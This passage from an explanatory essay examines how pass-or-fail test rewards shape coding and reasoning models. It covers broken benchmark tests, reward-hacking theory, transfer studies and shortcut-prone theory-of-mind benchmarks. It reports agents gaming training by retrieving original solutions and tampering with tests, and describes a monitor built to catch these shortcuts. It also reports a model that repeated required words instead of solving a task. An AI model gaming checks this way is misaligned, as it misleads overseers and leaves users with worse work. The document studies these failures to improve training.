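OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a task from a project called flipt, whose "is not one of" operator originally behaved exactly like "is one of". The programmers later corrected it, but the benchmark used the earlier tests, which require the mistaken behavior, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails. The tests could be no more correct than the original change, as in the example of the double-charging programmer.

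Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements its tests assume. Readers could then separate arbitrary requirements, such as a particular function name, from needs that a careful programmer could have inferred, which they can't do from a single pass rate.

### Whether maintainers would merge the code

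To count false passes, someone has to review solutions that passed the tests. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, did this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 issues, of which 265 changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and were not told who wrote each change.

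The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, and about half of the passing changes would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

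Some maintainers objected to the quality of the code, for instance because it ignored the project's standards. Such standards are an example of tacit knowledge, since maintainers apply them to every change but hardly anyone repeats them in an issue. Other maintainers found that a change broke something else, or that it was a clear false pass because it did not fix the reported problem.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because they had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise a change after the maintainers comment on it. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the objections. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is several generations old, and current models may do considerably better. METR found some signs that acceptance was rising more slowly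 than test scores, but this result depended on which models it included.

In METR's study, the maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, and would have merged a rejected change for only one of the 27 issues involved. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which examined whether the tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR checked only whether they had done so in these cases. A change can fail an unfair test and still be bad for other reasons. The 27 issues are also too few to settle the matter.

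Maintainers are closer to the stakeholders than a test suite is, but they can overlook the same things as the test writer. A maintainer of the shop's code who had not read the payment logs would probably merge the plain retry module. The study therefore measures how much of the maintainers' knowledge the tests leave out, and would not detect a need that the maintainers had also overlooked.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

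A test tries a program on a few inputs, while a proof can cover every case. For the retry module, a programmer might prove this statement:

for every order o, if the payment for o times out, then o is eventually completed.

Given suitable assumptions about the payment company, the plain retry module satisfies the statement, and a proof checker will accept the proof. The checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before and that the last step is the statement. It does not check whether the statement captures what the owner needs. The customers' requirement, charges(o) = 1 for every order o, is a separate statement that goes unchecked unless somebody writes it down.

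Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined what machine-checked proofs had left out in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications.

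The researchers found no bugs in the protocols the computers use to coordinate, although they searched for them specifically. These protocols are notoriously difficult to get right, and mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The proofs evidently worked for what they covered, and the failures came from what the developers had assumed or omitted. Chapar's developers, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can deliver a message twice. An old update could therefore arrive again and overwrite a newer one. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the domain knowledge K was false.

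One of the specification bugs closely resembles the double charge. If the network delivered the same request twice, IronFleet's server recognized the repetition and carried out the request only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the server still passed verification because the specification did not require the protection. The developers replied that they already knew this. They had proved a property called linearizability, which in their understanding did not include carrying out each request exactly once. The researchers still count it as a bug because applications generally expect this protection. The developers added a comment to the code stating what the specification did not cover.

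The other specification bug was a slip. A program that used Chapar was supposed to confirm that a photo had arrived whenever a message announced it. The check tested the message a second time instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

Fonseca and colleagues propose finding such gaps with a tool that disables parts of a program's code. If the program still passes verification, the specification may be missing a requirement. Developers could check the tests that compute a reward in the same way. But this method finds only requirements that the program already meets. IronFleet's developers had built the protection against repeated requests but left it out of the specification. The programmer of the plain retry module never thought of such protection, so there would be nothing to disable.

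### Correct answers to unintended problems

Mathematicians also leave out conditions when they write a problem down. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a Google DeepMind case study, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) applied an AI system to 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system checked its own answers and narrowed them to 212 candidates, and human experts graded 200 of these. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those solved the problem Erdős intended, while the rest solved it only as worded. Of the 13, five appeared to be new solutions and eight were already in the literature.

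A problem is much more likely to be solved if a missing condition has made it easy, and the 50 cases are only 7% of the 700 problems attempted, so they don't show that four out of five Erdős problems have faulty wording. Reinforcement learning could have the same bias, because a model earns rewards only on problems it can solve, and misworded problems may be among the easiest.

Experts judged the answers in this study, which were written in ordinary mathematical prose. A proof checker would not have caught the misreadings. If someone had translated the problems into Lean exactly as worded, valid formal proofs of all 63 answers would have earned the full reward.

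An appendix on one of the problems shows how omitting a single condition can change what is being asked. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colors needed so that no line joins two points of the same color. The problem asks for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, in which any n points include a sizable share with no lines between them. The correct version also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, but the system received a version without this requirement and answered with a graph that has more points. The researchers had to repair one step of the proof by adding an assumption, and the repaired proof is valid for the question as transcribed but does not answer the correct version.

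In another case, nobody was sure what the correct version was. Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, solved Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognized case of an AI autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature. The problem's wording on the website was vague, and Erdős, who died in 1996, could not be asked which interpretation he had intended. Lean requires a precise statement, so somebody or something had to choose an interpretation before the checker could verify a proof.

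## What a model can learn from a pass-or-fail reward

When a test suite or proof checker returns only pass or fail for each attempt, the training algorithm can only compare attempts that got different results. It doesn't receive the reason for a failure or an example of a better answer.

### How verdicts change the model

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the workhorse of current RLVR. The model attempts the same task several times, often eight, and these attempts form a group. Each attempt i earns a reward Rᵢ of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The algorithm then computes the attempt's advantage,

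Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose six of eight attempts at the payment module pass. The mean reward μ is 0.75, and the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail rewards is √(μ(1 − μ)) ≈ 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ +0.58, and each failure gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ −1.73. The eight advantages add up to zero, so each of the two failures counts three times as much as each of the six passes.

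Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent reads the payment logs, writes a working module and adds a pointless comment, training makes all three more likely. Over many groups, the effect on comments should roughly cancel out, because attempts with pointless comments pass about as often as those without. Actions that help pass the tests occur more often in passing attempts, so the effect on them accumulates.

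If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the algorithm sets every advantage to zero. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If each attempt passes with probability p, a group of eight is silent with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. They calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent across 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates.

*DAPO* (2025) describes a variant that discards groups whose attempts all pass or all fail, then samples more tasks until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. This keeps tasks that contribute nothing out of the average. But it discards tasks whose tests are too weak to fail any attempt along with tasks the model has mastered, since both produce eight passes.

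### Differences that no test detects

Suppose all eight payment modules complete the order after a timeout, but three first check whether the order is already paid, while the other five charge the customer again. If the tests check only for a completed order, all eight pass and get an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the difference. If the tests also count charges, only three pass. Each of the three gets an advantage of +1.29, and each of the other five gets −0.77.

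Double charging can also go unpenalized when some attempts in a group fail. If two of eight attempts fail because of a typing error, the six that pass all get an advantage of +0.58, including any that charge twice. Training can even favor the worse design, because looking up an order takes extra code, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose four plain retry modules all pass, while two of four careful modules fail because of a bug in the lookup. The plain modules then have an average advantage of +0.58 and the careful ones an average of −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to write modules that charge customers twice, even though no test rewards double charging.

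Such correlations can also help. If agents that read the logs make fewer mistakes of other kinds, training encourages reading logs even when no test counts charges. But the reward contains information about a need only if meeting that need changes some attempt's score. Yin and colleagues found a comparable limit in conversation, where models trained with a verifier performed far worse than models trained with a reward model.

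OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro gives a rough idea of how often tests check too little. This was the fault human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review found it in 4.1%. The true share is probably higher, because people reviewed only the tasks that an automated filter had flagged. These figures also cover only tests that check the requested feature incompletely, so they would not include a test suite that ignores a need nobody mentioned.

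### What hidden tests can reward

A good counterargument is that when hidden tests check something the instruction leaves out, they reward an agent that can work it out from the project.

Reviewers in OpenAI's audit used nearby code and a project's conventions to separate ambiguity that a programmer could reasonably resolve from requirements that nobody could infer. For example, every existing function in a project might report an error by returning a message instead of stopping the program. A hidden test may require a new function to do the same, even though the instruction doesn't mention errors. Attempts that began by reading the neighboring functions will then pass more often, and training will make such reading more common. A test that requires an arbitrary function name mostly rewards luck or memory.

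In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) show how far hidden tests can change a model's working habits. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with openly available parameters, using only reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks an attempt satisfied, or zero if it caused any existing test to fail. An attempt that satisfied all 12 checks but broke one of 100 existing tests therefore scored zero, while one that satisfied only 3 and broke nothing scored 0.25.

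Partial credit also reduces the number of silent groups. If the model solves a task one time in ten, a pass-or-fail reward produces a silent group in 43% of groups of eight attempts. With partial credit, eight incomplete attempts can still earn different rewards if some completed more of the task than others.

The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing projects, its success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. Before training, failed attempts on that benchmark had usually come close, with the median one passing 86% of the target tests. Mehta and colleagues compared attempts by the old and new models and found that the new one implemented the whole specification and kept track of what must not break. It also based its own tests on the requirements instead of the code it had just written.

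Each of these habits plausibly comes from the reward. An agent loses partial credit for forgetting a requirement and all credit for breaking existing behavior, and because it can't see the tests, it has to decide for itself what to check. The comparison covered only pairs from tasks that the new model had newly solved, so it shows what success looked like but not how consistently the model behaved this way.

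An agent with these habits might well replay a recorded timeout in the shop and notice the second charge. But the training instructions spelled out edge cases, interfaces and what had to stay unchanged, so the reward mainly trained the model to complete written requirements. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to infer unstated needs.

### What projects usually want

A model that meets an unstated requirement may have learned what the projects in its training data usually need, without working out what this particular user needs. GPT-5.2's memory of the Django setting is an extreme case of this.

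A more useful habit would be to look up every order before retrying a payment. If the tests for payment tasks usually count charges, training will encourage this habit, and the shop owner will get a good module from an agent that never opened the logs. Suppose another developer asks for a module that retries after a timeout, but wants to use it to test whether a payment company blocks duplicate charges. This developer needs the second request to go out, so the habit that protected the shop's customers would prevent the test from working.

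The training reward is the same whether a model writes code out of habit or infers what is needed from the project's files, as long as the resulting code is the same. A researcher could tell the two apart by giving a model the same instruction in two projects whose files point to different needs. A model that uses the files as evidence will write a different module for each project instead of repeating its habitual one.

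Habits are still valuable, because sometimes a project contains no evidence of what the user needs, and the best available guess is what users usually need. An agent that can talk to the user has to decide whether that guess is good enough to act on without asking.

### When asking pays

Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, and count a correct result as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Guessing then earns p on average. If a clarifying question always leads to a correct result but costs c in time and annoyance, asking earns 1 − c. Asking is better when

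p < 1 − c.

If the agent has a probability p = 0.7 of guessing correctly, it should ask a question when the penalty for asking is less than 0.3. With a penalty of 0.1, its expected reward is 0.9 if it asks and 0.7 if it guesses. With a penalty of 0.4, its expected reward for asking falls to 0.6, so it should guess.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule, that an agent should ask when the expected improvement in the outcome exceeds the penalty for asking. If a correct result is worth U, a reliable answer improves the expected outcome by U(1 − p). Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and the agent is 95% sure (p = 0.95). When U is 1, the agent should not ask, because the expected gain is only 0.05. When U is 10, the gain is 0.5 and the agent should ask. In the paper's experiments, a correct medical diagnosis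 was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal in a game. An agent that always asks below a fixed level of confidence would not take this difference into account.

Users can also give wrong answers. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember people's preferences, includes the probability ε that an answer is wrong. Asking is then worthwhile only if c + ε < 1 − p. With p = 0.7, asking is not worthwhile if more than 30% of the answers are wrong, even when c = 0. The agent can reduce ε by asking a better question, for example by showing the shop owner the duplicate charges instead of asking vaguely about timeouts.

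The agent could also look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search records, ask a person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. That chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

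Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, since the person can reply while it works. They assume in their model that people and records are always right. In the shop, the logs are right and the owner is wrong, so searching is more valuable than it would be under that assumption.

### Questions that nobody answers

An agent can learn to ask questions only if asking sometimes raises its reward. In Mehta and colleagues' training loop, the agent could run shell commands but had nobody to talk to. If an agent in such a loop stops to ask a question, the tests run on an unfinished project and the attempt fails.

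Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two stop to ask a question and six guess, and four of the guesses are right. The mean reward is 0.5, so each correct guess gets an advantage of +1, while each wrong guess and each question gets −1. Guessing has an average advantage of +0.33, so training makes questions rarer. Even if the model asks in seven of eight attempts, one lucky guess will push it towards guessing, because that guess gets +2.65 while each question gets −0.38. Asking might have been the best choice with a real owner, but the reward in this training environment doesn't reflect that.

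If the agent asks, gets no reply and carries on, it passes about as often as if it had not asked. Its expected reward is then p, the same as for guessing straight away, minus any penalty for the extra steps. Without a penalty, training neither consistently discourages asking nor encourages it. A limit on the length of an attempt is enough to create one. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and measurements are needed to establish whether models trained this way do guess more when information is missing.

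Results differ when a user answers the model's questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports training a model with simulated users, which are language models that reply from a hidden specification. In tests with a patient user and a fixed amount of asking, the model recovered 27.7% of the missing information before training and 78.2% after. When it could not ask, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after. The model had learned to get information from a user but had become no better at working it out alone.

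Training with a user who answers questions does not guarantee that a model learns to ask good ones. When c = 0, asking raises the expected reward whenever p is below 1, so the reward does not discourage questions that burden the user. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one version of their agent without a penalty for questions. It asked more and more questions that the simulated user could not answer, or could answer only after extra work. Another version, rewarded only for completing the task, became worse at following preferences about the conversation, such as asking questions only at the beginning, and its score for this fell from 69.1 to 57.4 on the coding task.

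Even a bonus for asking questions has no effect unless attempts within a group receive different bonuses. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested a bonus for questions that repair a misunderstanding. Only 2–7% of groups received a signal that differed from the task reward, and the bonus did not change success on new tasks.

### Why optimization widens the gap

Another problem is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Early in training, many attempts fail because the code doesn't work, and fixing it improves both the test score and the result for the user. Once the model handles most of what the tests check, more of the remaining ways to raise the score may exploit quirks of the tests. The score can then keep rising while the result for the user gets worse.

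Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. They compare policies, meaning ways of choosing actions, by the average reward J that each one earns. A training reward J₁ and the true reward J₂ are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The training reward favors π′ even though π does better on the true reward. Suppose π′ always writes the plain retry module, π writes the careful one with a lookup that works half the time, and the tests check only for completion. On orders where the first charge went through, π′ gets a training reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while π gets 0.5 on both. Reward hacking occurs when training on an imperfect reward like this one leads to poor results on the true reward.

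Leaving something out of a reward is not always harmful. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the reward omits only the kitchen, the robot can never earn more reward by cleaning fewer rooms. If the reward also omits the bedroom, the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms.

Even the safer reward fails once the robot can act with some randomness. Under that reward, always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns less than cleaning the attic 60% of the time and nothing else. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that when all such random policies are allowed, a reward that ranks them differently from the true reward is hackable unless one of the two rewards is constant, and a model can't learn anything from a constant training reward.

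*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this definition is too restrictive because it rules out almost every reward usable in practice. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it conservative. The definition covers only whether the two rewards could ever disagree about which policy is better, not whether training will find such a case. The Qwen Team's claim in *The Verification Horizon* that sustained optimization makes reward hacking inevitable therefore goes further than the theorem, though the team has experimental evidence that reward hacking happens in coding.

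### Catching the shortcuts

The Qwen Team examined how its model obtained passes during training. In 4.32% of attempts, the agent retrieved material containing the solution, such as the original pull request. These attempts passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47.29% of the time, in an environment the team had already secured against several known tricks. Actions associated with passing get a positive advantage on average, so training should make the agent retrieve solutions more often. The comparison is only suggestive, because solutions may be easier to find for easy tasks.

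The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including its commands, network traffic and opened files. It checks for suspicious patterns, such as a search for the original pull request, and training penalizes the attempts that match. An AI reviewer periodically examines recent attempts for new tricks and adds them to the monitor's list of patterns.

The team compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. With the monitor, the average share of tasks passed by a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from 68.79% to 61.09%, so anyone who looked only at that number would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. Without the monitor, the clean pass rate dropped sharply late in training while the overall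 rate could remain high, as expected under Goodhart's law.

"Clean" here means that an attempt passed without triggering the monitor. The same monitor shaped the training and counted the shortcuts, so any trick it misses counts as clean, and the true rate of shortcuts may be higher than 0.56%. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a developer can change how a model obtains its passes.

The monitor does not change what the tests check. It penalizes an agent that finds the original programmer's retry module online and copies it. But an agent that writes the same module itself passes without a penalty, even though the module still charges the shop's customers twice.

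## Whether training on maths and code improves open-ended work

Nobody can write tests for every request, so RLVR can help with most requests only if what a model learns on testable tasks carries over to others. A model that has solved thousands of mathematics problems may have learned to check its assumptions, and so might look through the payment logs before writing the retry module, even if no test rewarded it for doing so. Researchers have looked for such transfer by training models on tasks with checkable answers and testing them on other tasks.

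### Separating the prompts from the reward

Comparisons between RLVR and RLHF usually mix up the effect of the training prompts with the effect of the kind of reward. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. Every run in their main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many fields collected from the web, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a reference answer, or from a reward model, which scored the whole response without seeing a reference.

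The team measured mathematics with MATH500, a set of 500 problems, and open-ended quality with Arena-Hard (500 requests) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 requests). For both open-ended tests, another language model compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
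|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 65.9 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 73.7 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

The five trained models are almost equally good at mathematics. Differences of a point or two mean little, since repeating one run with a different random seed changed most scores by up to two points. Training on chat prompts raised the MATH500 score about as much as training on mathematics problems did, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics.

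The models perform very differently on open-ended requests, and both the training prompts and the reward matter. Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised Arena-Hard scores by only 1.6 points when the prompts were maths problems, but by 7.8 points when they were web questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model helps mainly when responses can differ in more than the final answer, and competition problems leave little room for such differences.

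Longer or better formatted responses explain at most part of the advantage of chat training. With length and formatting controlled for, the model trained on chat scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard, against 62.8 for the one trained on mathematics with a verifier. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the two models the same way but gave lower scores with a smaller gap, 40.5 against 32.8.

When a model received both kinds of training, their order affected its scores. A model trained first on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval. In the opposite order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2 and left Arena-Hard roughly unchanged.

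### A large gain that levels off

RLVR on mathematics improves performance on open-ended requests, but the improvement plateaus. Measured from the untrained model, it gained 71% as much as chat training on Arena-Hard and 45% as much on AlpacaEval. Most of that gain came early. Between the fifth and fifteenth passes through the prompts, its AlpacaEval score rose only from 27.2 to 29.9, while the score for chat training rose from 42.4 to 61.2. More verifiable data doesn't seem to help much either. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

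Much of the early gain is probably the model learning to answer at all. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the untrained model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after RLVR on mathematics. A verifier gives no reward for a solution that never reaches an answer, so training favors responses that address the question and then stop, which is useful for almost any request.

An experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, supports this explanation. RLVR on mathematics raised its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0 to 27.2 and its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3, whereas chat training with the reward model raised them to 45.9 and 35.1. The Llama model also improved less at mathematics, so it had less to transfer. Still, the Llama result is more relevant to a shop owner's coding agent, which already knows how to answer a request.

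Yin and colleagues tested models of three to eight billion parameters on single responses without extended reasoning, so their results may not hold for large agents that work for hours. They also measured how highly a judge rates a response, which doesn't establish whether the response meets an unstated need. In one of their chat prompts, a teacher wants help with a science project and asks whether to provide more information. The reward model has to score the reply without the information the teacher would have added.

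### From one checkable task to another

Other experiments show how far skills carry over between tasks with checkable answers. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the solutions. They trained a small Qwen model on one category of puzzle and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on algebra or games lowered its score by about two points on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text.

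Such gains depend heavily on the starting model. After training on the library's mathematics tasks, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on an established mathematics benchmark, while a Llama model of similar size gained 1.1.

Training on one kind of task can also make a model much worse at another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained Qwen model on CountDown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The model got better at logic puzzles, but its average score on two programming benchmarks fell from 67.5 to 29.6. The instruction-tuned version lost only about two points in programming after the same training.

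When Li and colleagues trained on code instead, the pretrained model's MATH500 score fell from 56.4 to 50.8, and the instruction-tuned model's rose from 69.0 to 72.0. They attribute the pretrained model's losses to the rigid format of the code tasks, which led it to write answers to other tasks in a form the checker could not read. If so, the model may have reasoned as well as before. Yin and colleagues saw something similar in a model that made only one pass through the mathematics prompts. Its score on HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, fell from 58.5 before training to 7.3, while the model that completed the training reached 82.9.

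Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, wanted guarantees instead of averages. They trained four copies of a four-billion-parameter model, one each on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and tested each copy on the other three subjects. For each of the twelve combinations, they calculated a score that the model would exceed with high probability on new tasks in that subject:

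R ≥ R̂ − (1 + 1/√n) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

R is the true average score, R̂ is the measured one, m is the number of test tasks, n is the number of attempts at each task, and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With 4,096 tasks, 64 attempts at each and a 5% risk, the guaranteed score is about 2.4 percentage points below the measured one.

In nine of the twelve combinations, even the guaranteed score was higher than the original model's. Training on mathematics transferred best, with a guaranteed gain of 25.9 points in general knowledge. The worst combination was training on database queries and testing on mathematics, where the guaranteed score was 4.0 points below the original model's. Without the safety margin, the measured loss was less than two points.

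The formula works for a new subject only if someone has a sample of its tasks and a way to score them. To get its guarantee for requests like the shop owner's, someone would need many such requests and a record of everything each person needed, including needs they had not noticed. RLVR does not supply that sample by itself.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone kept or improved their abilities in other areas, while models trained to imitate mathematical solutions often lost some. This is one reason to expect RLVR to transfer more broadly than imitation. It also makes it less likely that RLVR destroys what pretraining taught a model about people, but it doesn't show that RLVR adds to it.

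### Constraints that no one trained on

Some requirements are explicit and easy to check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, asked whether RLVR on some of these constraints helps a model follow others. They trained Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 29 new types of constraint and the 25 types in IFEval, an older benchmark, then tested it on IFBench, a new benchmark with 58 types that did not occur in training.

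The model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The skill therefore carried over to new types of constraint, though the model still failed more than half of the time on IFBench. Its score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on constraints about word choice, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on counting. Training on several constraints at once and on a wider range of numbers helped the model generalize.

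But its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In the paper's example of what can go wrong, the prompt contains a word problem about finding a flower shop's most profitable price. It also requires a minimum length, some highlighted passages and several unrelated words, such as "shoulder" and "interview". The model printed the required words in bold over and over and never worked out the price.

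The flower shop had said it wanted a price, so the model failed to follow the prompt and did not need to guess at hidden needs. The verifier checked only the constraints, and the model learned to put them ahead of the task. A judge that saw the prompts without the constraints also preferred the model's responses from before this training.

Pyatkin and colleagues then combined the verifier with a reward model. When the verifier's score was positive, they added 1 if the reward model's score was above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. The resulting model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, nearly as high as before training, but only 30 on IFBench. Adding the reward model restored most of the general quality but eliminated about three quarters of the improvement on new constraints. Other settings differed between the two runs, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

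### Stories about what people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Tests of it come closer to inferring a user's needs than maths problems or formatting constraints do. In a typical test, one person puts an object in a box and leaves the room, and another person moves it. The model has to say where the first person will look. Harder questions ask what one person believes about another's belief, such as where Anne thinks Ben thinks the object is. Each question has one correct answer, so researchers can use these tests for RLVR.

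*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), an early study, reports that RLVR raised a half-billion-parameter model's score from 23.8% to 85.8% on questions with four nested beliefs, although training had included no more than three. A larger model in the study scored higher than GPT-4o on the whole benchmark, Hi-ToM.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found that gains from training transferred poorly. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on every combination of three theory-of-mind datasets. Accuracy on the FANToM benchmark, for example, rose from 27% to more than 90%. But on OpenToM, which they kept out of training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. The models that had mastered yes-or-no questions about FANToM's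 conversations also improved little at listing which characters in those conversations knew a fact.

Sarangi and Salam found that training reversed the usual order of difficulty on Hi-ToM. The untrained model did best on questions about one person's belief. The trained model scored 73.3% on those questions and 94.2% on questions about four nested beliefs, which suggests that it learned a pattern in the stories.

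In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) identified such a pattern in Hi-ToM. A model can answer with the place where the object was when the outermost person in the question left the room, and ignore everyone else's beliefs. This rule gets 95% of all questions right and 99% of those with three or four nested beliefs. The authors found shortcuts in four of eight popular datasets, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training.

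The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with datasets in which they had found no shortcuts. After RLVR on OpenToM, a seven-billion-parameter model improved from 46.4% to 89.1% on that benchmark. On ToMATO, a different benchmark based on conversations, it improved from 67.5% to 70.4%, while a model trained to imitate correct answers fell to 56.8%. The RLVR model also gained nine points on ExploreToM, but that dataset has shortcuts, so the smaller gain on ToMATO is better evidence of transfer.

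Zhong and colleagues also made small changes to the stories that reversed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the RLVR model's score fell by 7.9 points and the imitation-trained model's by 17.1. RLVR had evidently taught the model to pay more attention to the sentences that determine the answer. In one story, someone moves a banana out of Matthew's reach, and the model is asked about his attitude. The story includes a sentence saying that he loves bananas. The shop request had no such sentence about the customers, so an agent would have to find out from the logs that there was anything to ask about.

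A model may also identify what someone believes but fail to use that belief when predicting what they will do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker secretly swaps it for almond milk. A model may correctly answer that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk and still predict that she will replace it. The researchers used RLVR to train models to write a rule, such as "if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it", before answering. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for RLVR with free-form reasoning.

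That improvement is less impressive for the problem it was meant to solve. Two of the four benchmarks have known shortcuts, and the largest model gained more than ten points on each. It gained 1.1 points on BigToM, the only one of the four that tests the step from belief to action. The reward checked only the answer and the form of the rule, so a model could earn it with a meaningless rule.

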